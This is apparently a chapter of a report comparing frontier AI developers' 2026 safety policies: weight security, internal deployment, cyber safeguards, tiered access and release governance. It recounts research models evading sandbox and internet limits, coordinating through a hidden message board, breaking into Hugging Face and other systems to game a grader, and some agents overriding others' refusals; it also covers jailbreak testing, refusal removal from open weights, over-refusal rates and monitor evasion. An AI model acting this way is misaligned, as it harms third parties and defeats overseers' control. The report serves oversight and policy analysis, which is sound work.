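Anthropic said it made the change because it was concerned about large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they would not change the risk much.

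The trouble with this argument is that a company can fix a jailbreak but can't take back a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers find ten universal jailbreaks a year and Anthropic closes each within a week. That gives attackers 70 days of access a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance each year of an insider leaking the weights, and that a leaked model stays useful to attackers for three years. Each year's risk of a leak then adds an expected

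0.05 × 3 × 365 ≈ 55 days

Theft of a model's weights can matter almost as much as jailbreaks, even when it is far less likely. An insider working for a state would probably keep the weights secret, which is a better reason for leaving such insiders out of a standard meant to guard against amateurs with pathogens. That reason doesn't apply to an angry engineer who wants to publish the weights.

### Anthropic's advice and Anthropic's plan

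For more capable models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Companies would defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so two developers under the same enforceable rules would not have to guard against theft by each other. Because security at this level is expensive, this exception gives developers and governments a reason to agree on such rules.

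Anthropic's recommendation for automated research also covers malicious employees with the highest level of access. A developer would need an internal usage policy and controls strong enough to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting around it.

Anthropic said in November that it had met its automated research threshold, so this advice now applies to Anthropic too. The company does not promise to reach level 4 itself. It does promise "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and has AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

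Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required at least ASL-4 security once the company reached the highest research threshold, dramatic acceleration. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because it doesn't want to be bound to measures that its competitors ignore. This change turned the security requirement into a recommendation a few months before the company reached the threshold.

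### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it never meant to release. It calls the most important of them Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time. It later tested this model and others on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution.

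The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions. They improvised a message board on a shared internal service and used it to trade discoveries and divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. They looked for the answers to those unsolved tasks on other companies' computers.

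OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later response did not know what this meant. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests.

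By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for other systems. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

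Hugging Face detected the intruder, began to contain it, and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. The company began stopping the tests, connected its models to the attack the next day, and announced its involvement on July 21. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data. The company shut down and encrypted Internal Model 1, restricted access to it, and delayed other training.

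The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Many already had the right answers, but after reading about the benchmark online, they believed the grader would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others set aside their doubts when another agent told them to go ahead.

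The test conditions explain part of this. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models run with so that it could measure what the models could do. In later experiments, a model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The company's monitors weren't running on these tests either. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

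OpenAI chose the protections for the test before it knew how dangerous the model was, because the test was meant to find that out. Any policy that ties safeguards to measured ability has this weakness.

### From the incident to Astra's release

Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The finding about Astra's cyber abilities came after the attack and led to a second round of restrictions. Accounts of that summer sometimes confuse the two events.

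| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 19–21 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, traces the attack to its own models and says so publicly |
| Between late July and August 18 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and pauses internal Astra work that falls short of its new security rules |
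| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says that its largest planned training run is on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI said the two-week pause, which covered some of Astra's training, was a response to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

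The stop was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under tighter rules, and OpenAI moved its safety research to the new secure systems first. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also listed stricter controls, and it stopped only the work that did not yet meet them. This is consistent with the rule if the list counts as a Critical standard. But OpenAI wrote the standard at about the time it needed one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the standard to fit its development schedule.

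OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while competitors carried on. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first changed the environments in which models run. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that executes code written by a model. It has also separated risky work from the internet, so that breaking into one service should no longer be enough to reach it. The strictest version of these rules applies to Astra and other work on cyber models. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and limits who can open them.

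OpenAI's monitoring previously covered most internal use of coding agents and many large training runs. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, monitoring covers every use of tools, including everyday work by staff. Simple classifiers check each token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions in full.

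At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, monitoring Astra agents that occupied 1,000 chips would take about 200 more, or one-sixth of the combined total. Monitoring would be a smaller share of all the computing used in training, but the overhead is still enough to tempt a company to monitor only what it thinks is risky, which is roughly what OpenAI did before July.

OpenAI has published a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it also expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects it. In July, 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and OpenAI's alert.

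Under the second limit, staff would also need a reason to let tests continue, so being unsure would no longer be enough. On June 27 the people on call could let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop them. Staff could still misjudge an alert, as they did in June, but they would have to reach a firm conclusion first. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically, which would remove most of the delay.

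OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that a sufficiently capable model may be able to evade its monitors. Monitoring can therefore only be a second line of defence, behind training the model to behave well.

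OpenAI has also changed that training. It now rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely when a task is impossible, and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. These changes address the cause of the July incident more directly than a better sandbox does, because the agents started looking for a way out when they could not solve their tasks.

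The last new control is an alignment evaluation that a new Astra model must pass before internal use. The model then goes through a period of restricted use before more of the company can have it as a coding agent. The system card describes this process without giving a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the evaluation is. The timing is still important, because a company that waits until release to test alignment may already have let the model write much of its code.

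### What each policy requires for internal use

| | Before staff use a dangerous model | During training and testing | Against misuse by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A review of high-risk uses, if the model has reached a level for AI research or for stealth | Security for the weights; other safeguards where appropriate | Background checks and access limits |
| Anthropic | Approval of relevant decisions by a designated official | Plans to log and analyse all critical development work | The same logs, searched for worrying behaviour |
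| OpenAI, for Astra | An alignment evaluation, then restricted use | Isolation, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools | Encryption and access limits on the weights |

Google treats misuse and AI research differently. If a model reaches a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google must judge its safeguards against misuse adequate before deploying the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Google considers the risk from its own staff small enough for ordinary controls. This seems reasonable for biology, where the public includes far more potential attackers than Google's workforce does. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, since one disgruntled employee with an unrestricted model could do a lot of damage.

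Google also requires a review before any high-risk internal deployment of a model that reaches one of the AI research levels or the lower level for stealth and situational awareness. At the AI research levels, the review must include a safety case. Google makes this distinction because the danger from a model at these levels comes largely from the company's own use of it. If the risk is too high, Google adds protections such as monitoring the model's reasoning. The rule explicitly excludes further development, so a model still in training or testing doesn't need the same approval.

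Anthropic relies more on disclosure, although its Risk Reports have to cover only some internal models. When Anthropic starts using one of those models between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. It must also follow the safeguards it has described, or track and report noteworthy departures from them.

In the August report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, for tasks carried out by agents and for generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model was noticeably better than the public one at many internal tasks and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Without the report, outsiders might never have known that the model existed, but they learned of it only after Anthropic's staff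 had come to rely on it.

OpenAI's written policy is less detailed than its current practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for including the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but found almost nothing in it about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The controls of August 2026 are much more specific, but OpenAI set them out in announcements and a system card, so it can change them without revising a policy until it finishes rewriting the framework.

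None of the three written policies would clearly have required live monitoring of the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Google's review covers deployments, and a capability test is probably not a deployment. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models would at most have required a published analysis. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, which it had not assigned to any model at the time. The companies wrote these rules mainly with released models in mind. OpenAI filled the gap in practice after an accident, and Google and Anthropic could fill it in their policies by naming training and testing as activities that need their own safeguards.

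### Keeping a model internal for good

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their companies can safely release their best models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. One proposal is to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. Some insiders think this doesn't go far enough and want to stop training new ones.

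Keeping a model internal removes one large source of danger, misuse by outsiders. A public model may have hundreds of millions of users, and a few of them will want to build a weapon. An internal model is used only by the company's staff, who number in the thousands and whose identities are known. Nobody outside can jailbreak the model or train a copy on its answers. If the model's main danger is helping amateurs make biological weapons, keeping it internal would eliminate most of the risk.

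It does little about the other dangers in this section. The weights can still be stolen, and a state that can't buy access to the best model has a stronger reason to steal them. The company would also use the model for its most sensitive work, including building the next model, where sabotage would do the most harm. Internal Model 1 reached Hugging Face's servers even though it was never meant for release.

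An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and it may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Mills reports, neither company rules out keeping future models internal.

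Keeping a model internal would also reduce outside scrutiny, because most current checks depend on release. Google's full capability assessment is due before a model's first external deployment. System cards accompany public launches, and outside testers usually get access shortly before launch. A company that never released its best model could skip most of these checks without breaking its policy. Customers and independent researchers, who find many of a model's faults after launch, would never see it, and defenders couldn't use it.

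An internal-only model would also give a small group of people abilities that nobody else had. The group could use the model to get ahead in business, research or politics, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. Internal controls that bind even the chief executive matter most in this situation, but Anthropic has so far only recommended them.

A company could also withhold a model but release some of its output. Mills points to an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This approach works well for mathematics, because others can check a proof without trusting or using the model that wrote it. Releasing a large computer program is riskier, because a misaligned model could hide a flaw that reviewers miss.

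If a model would be dangerous even inside the company, the remaining option is to delay training it. Both companies have done this on a small scale. OpenAI delayed its largest training run until new security was in place, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model for the same reason. A delay at this stage sets the company back more than a late launch, because the company also goes without the model's help in its own research. It is also the only one of these measures that protects against all three of theft, misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model, because the model does not yet exist.

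## Safeguards and access limits for released models

Once a company releases a model, it does not know most of the users, so it has to identify the few dangerous ones from what they type and what they can prove about themselves. Suppliers of ordinary AI tools usually rely on terms of use and perhaps a filter for abusive content. Developers of the strongest models add several more layers of safeguards because they expect a determined attacker to get past any one of them.

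### What happens to a dangerous request

OpenAI has trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse requests for working software attacks, even when the user disguises the purpose. If the model starts to answer anyway, classifiers check the text as it appears. In higher-risk cases, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the system can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model checks the whole conversation, and withhold the answer if that model finds it breaks the rules. Flagged activity can also lead OpenAI to review the account's other conversations. Attackers and security researchers often ask the same questions, so a pattern over several weeks is better evidence than a single prompt.

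When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, and the user got a notice of the switch. Anthropic argues that this is much better for a legitimate user than a refusal. However, an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

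Fable's classifiers extend Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. The company promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which it trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The other ASL-3 measures against misuse are exemptions for trusted users, attacks by hired testers, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find ways to get past the protections) and intelligence about real attackers.

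For models that might help a specialist team design a new weapon, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. That range can include most questions about biology and chemistry, which Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons.

A company can look for patterns across conversations only if it stores them. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its strongest class of models for 30 days by default, including traffic from business customers, who often pay for a service that stores no data. It says that it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it.

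The last layer of safeguards protects against the model's own actions. OpenAI monitors public use of Astra much as it monitors internal use, and the monitoring system can stop a task automatically.

### What the 91.5% figure means

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of jailbreak requests that succeeded fell by a factor of almost five between the two models, which were released two months apart.

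The 91.5% figure is a share of the requests in OpenAI's own test set, not of attackers. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it until OpenAI notices. The figure also doesn't measure how harmful Astra's answers were when an attack succeeded. A model could score 100% by refusing every question about security, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of legitimate security requests that Astra refuses, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't include.

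OpenAI wrote in June that a protection is not robust enough if it works only on a fixed set of known attacks. For GPT-5.6, the company used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks. The search used more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years.

OpenAI reported the 91.5% as a gain in the model's own refusals, so it doesn't show how well all the layers work together. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and a classifier catches 90% of whatever the model lets through. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 410 attempts would get past the model, and 41 of those would also get past the classifier. With Astra, 85 would get past the model and eight or nine would get past both. But the disguises that work on Astra are probably the better ones, and may work on the classifier more often too. If the classifier caught only half of them, about 43 attempts would succeed, and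 the whole system would be no safer than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A bug bounty and a jailbreak

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards heavily before launch. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An external partner sent the model single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing window. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

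Later in June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and the less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the ban. By July 1 the models were available again, with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

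The bounty had shown only that its participants couldn't find a general way past the safeguards in the time they had. Rapid response was needed to fix the problem. OpenAI has a similar process, which runs around the clock for Astra. Staff reproduce a reported jailbreak, fix it, and add it to the tests that later versions must pass. Both companies can do this because every user's request goes through systems they control.

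### One model with several sets of permissions

A company that sets the same limits for everyone has to choose between helping attackers and obstructing defenders. It can instead run one model with different limits for different people. OpenAI gives ordinary users of Astra the standard safeguards and gives some vetted organisations a version that refuses less. If OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of security questions and the monitors consider more of the user's history. OpenAI's announcement gives no criteria for that judgement. A user wrongly judged high-risk might notice only that the model had become less helpful.

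Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model under different names. Fable has safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

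Tiered access makes the accounts of vetted users worth stealing. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in its programme to use a physical security key, and Anthropic requires organisations to replace the digital keys their software uses at least every seven days.

### Daybreak, Fairwind and Glasswing

Each of the three leading developers runs a programme that gives defenders access to cyber capabilities withheld from the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began as an invited group and is now part of its Cyber Verification Program.

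| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals and organisations for the Blue tier; organisations only for Red | Organisations, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms | Individuals and organisations for Defense; organisations only for Red Team and Specialized |
| What it unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some models. Red: fewer refusals on Astra too, plus special cyber models | Google's cyber models, and early access to Gemini 4 Argon | Looser safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, depending on the tier |
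| Main checks | Identity check and security key for individuals; stronger verification for Red | Background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record | Identity or business check; proof of professional testing work for Red Team; review with the US government for Specialized |
| Limits on use | Authorised work on systems the user owns or has permission to test | Internal security teams only, with access tracked | Up to 75 users in Red Team and 25 in Specialized |

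OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026 with an automated identity check. The company soon added levels for people willing to verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It introduced Daybreak in May and the Blue and Red tiers on August 10 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026).

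More people can now join the programme, but its Blue tier applies to fewer of the new models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the GPT-6.2 models. On September 1, OpenAI said Blue users would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities after a small group of testers. The programme's help page still describes this access as work in progress, even though the page has been updated to cover the GPT-6.2 models released in November.

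In July, Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners without publishing selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). It launched its Fairwind program on September 2 with a newer cyber model and more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells applicants to apply through their Google Cloud account team, which suits existing customers best.

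Four weeks later, Google applied the same idea to a general-purpose model. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Gemini 4 Argon went first to Fairwind members and Google's own teams, without its cyber guardrails. Google said it was still strengthening its protections against cyberattacks and weapons development. A staged release gives the developer time to improve such protections and gives defenders time to prepare.

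Anthropic began with the narrowest group. In April it named 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, choosing those whose code could lead to catastrophe if attacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

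In August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three access tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. At every tier, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* forbids uses such as extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference.

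A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing them. It also expected many other companies to have models this capable within six to 12 months. To clear 10,000 flaws in six months, software makers would have to fix about 55 a day, while the models kept finding new ones.

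### The government's request over GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had reported that the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. One of its sources said the government made the request because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

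Accounts differ on how much power the government had over individual customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), when the limits ended, a White House official denied that OpenAI had received any approval, saying it needed none. That may be formally right, but Anthropic had just withdrawn two models under a government directive, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

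OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The company had argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected more generally that limiting access would undermine the American strategy of winning the AI race through innovation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

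OpenAI also argued for wide access to GPT-5.6 because, in testing, the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out real attacks. OpenAI therefore expected defenders to gain more from it than attackers, but warned that this opportunity might narrow as models got better at attacking. Astra, which can turn unknown flaws into working attacks, has since weakened the argument, and OpenAI now restricts that ability more tightly.

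### What the limits cost

Most people these safeguards interrupt are harmless. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose they act in 4%, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. In a million sessions, the classifiers would interrupt 40,000, of which at most 100 could be malicious, so at least 399 of every 400 interruptions would affect someone with no bad intentions. The interruptions may still be justified if one of those 100 sessions would have led to a disaster. But some users, such as biologists, are interrupted far more often than others, such as accountants.

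OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may also wrongly stop an agent that has been running for a long time, even on work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are erring on the side of caution and will adjust their safeguards. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at Fable 5's launch and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model. Anthropic later defended its broad limits on biology on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI says it will keep calibrating its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

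Vetting also creates problems. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot overrule or explain a failed identity check. After finding a fault in its verification process, the company removed access from the affected individuals in the Blue tier. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Large firms can qualify more easily for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A company applying on behalf of its own testers can submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a recognised security certificate, along with evidence of the testers' skill. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work. These are sensible ways to keep out impostors, but they also exclude talented testers whose unaccredited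 firm is less than a year old. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to the first Mythos model, and argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

The AI companies also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, but a security firm in Anthropic's programme cannot yet get approval for a product that lets the firm's own customers query the model. Anthropic has a safety reason for this rule, since it couldn't vet those customers, but the rule also protects Claude Security from some competition. An outside body would be better placed to judge such cases. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run work of this kind.

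The companies have responded to complaints about unequal access by subsidising it and by making it easier to get. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI offers subsidised access to nonprofits, critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers, and Google lets any cloud customer use its repair tool with publicly available models. Subsidies don't help people who can't get permission. Anthropic's Defense tier does more for them, because individuals can apply and the company aims to decide within two days. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the strongest tools, so most of them will have to get access through routine approvals.

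### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model without an account and choose whether to use the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no traffic to monitor. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but users can remove those refusals with a little extra training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed them from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

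The Fable 5 episode shows how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Anthropic took the model offline, built a classifier against the jailbreak and restored access in under a month. If it had published the weights on June 9, neither the company nor the government could have recalled the copies on other people's computers.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internals. Defenders who would fail the vetting or who live in a region that Daybreak doesn't serve can use the model without asking permission.

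Google's framework recommends protecting a model's weights from theft once the model reaches a critical threshold. Publishing the weights removes that protection, so the framework has an exception for cases where Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It sets no fixed limit on the harm Google may accept.

The exception makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a model's main danger is that it finds software flaws, Google could withhold the weights until defenders had used the model to fix the most important programs. Publishing the weights would then do less damage. This reasoning doesn't apply to biology, because nobody can patch the human immune system and vaccines take much longer to distribute than software updates.

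Other developers of open models decide in different ways whether to release them. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model at the "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a well-equipped attacker might. It found that even this copy stayed below its High thresholds. OpenAI also compared the model with existing open models and concluded that it added little in biology.

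OpenAI's approach is more convincing because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into after release. But the test used 2025 training methods, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better ones. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to leave a margin for improvements it can't foresee, while one that hosts its model can tighten the limits when those improvements arrive.

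Comparing a new model only with those already available can also miss risk that builds up across releases. Suppose each new open model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the last. Every developer could truthfully say its own release changed little, but after ten releases an attack would be about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A developer could detect this cumulative increase by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline.

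METR's list of companies with a frontier policy did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese publishers of open models. Anthropic forecast that rivals would soon have models like Mythos and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If a rival published the weights of such a model, attackers could use it instead, and restrictions on Astra, Argon and Mythos would do much less to stop them.

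## Who approves a release and who checks the decision

Before a company releases a dangerous model, someone has to decide that its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say and is also responsible for the company's revenue. Directors, employees and outside reviewers check the decision, but few of them can stop a release.

### From test results to a decision

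At OpenAI, staff compile a model's test results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release.

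The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision. OpenAI says its leaders can act without the group, so the group can't block a launch by withholding its advice. The same leaders choose the group's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms, so they could decline to reappoint a member whose objections they disliked.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision. The board does not have to use these powers, and no release has to wait for it, so it may not act until after a launch.

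At Anthropic, the main document that needs approval is the Risk Report. The company's experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve it and decide whether it supports the company's plans for development and release. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Reports come out only every three to six months, so the officer approves relevant decisions about individual models in between.

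The board and the Trust must themselves approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, that is, if Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the role was "major". The officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the officer could be the one who judges whether their own decision needs the board's approval.

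Google leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. The February 2025 version named three councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous model. Naming a council lets outsiders ask who its members are and whether they also run the product, though it doesn't improve the council's decisions.

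| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and reviewers | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| What they approve | One release and its safeguards | A report on many models, with separate decisions on individual models | One release and its remaining risk |
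| What the board does | Can review and reverse decisions | Receives each report; must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated |

### What a safety case looks like

At all three companies, the decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A model that passes with one set of safeguards could fail if the company proposed to release it on looser terms.

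For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, which explains why the model is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case should show which claims its conclusion depends on and what evidence supports each one.

In the misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It also claims that, if such misalignment did exist, its defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

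A reviewer should spend most of the available time on the claim about hidden misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the defences fail. The combined risk is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%. If the chance of misalignment is actually 5%, the combined risk is 2%, and even perfect information about the defences would not correct that mistake. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which is one reason to doubt the claim.

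The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may find errors that people missed, but a misaligned model could write a reassuring review.

### Three standards for the same risk

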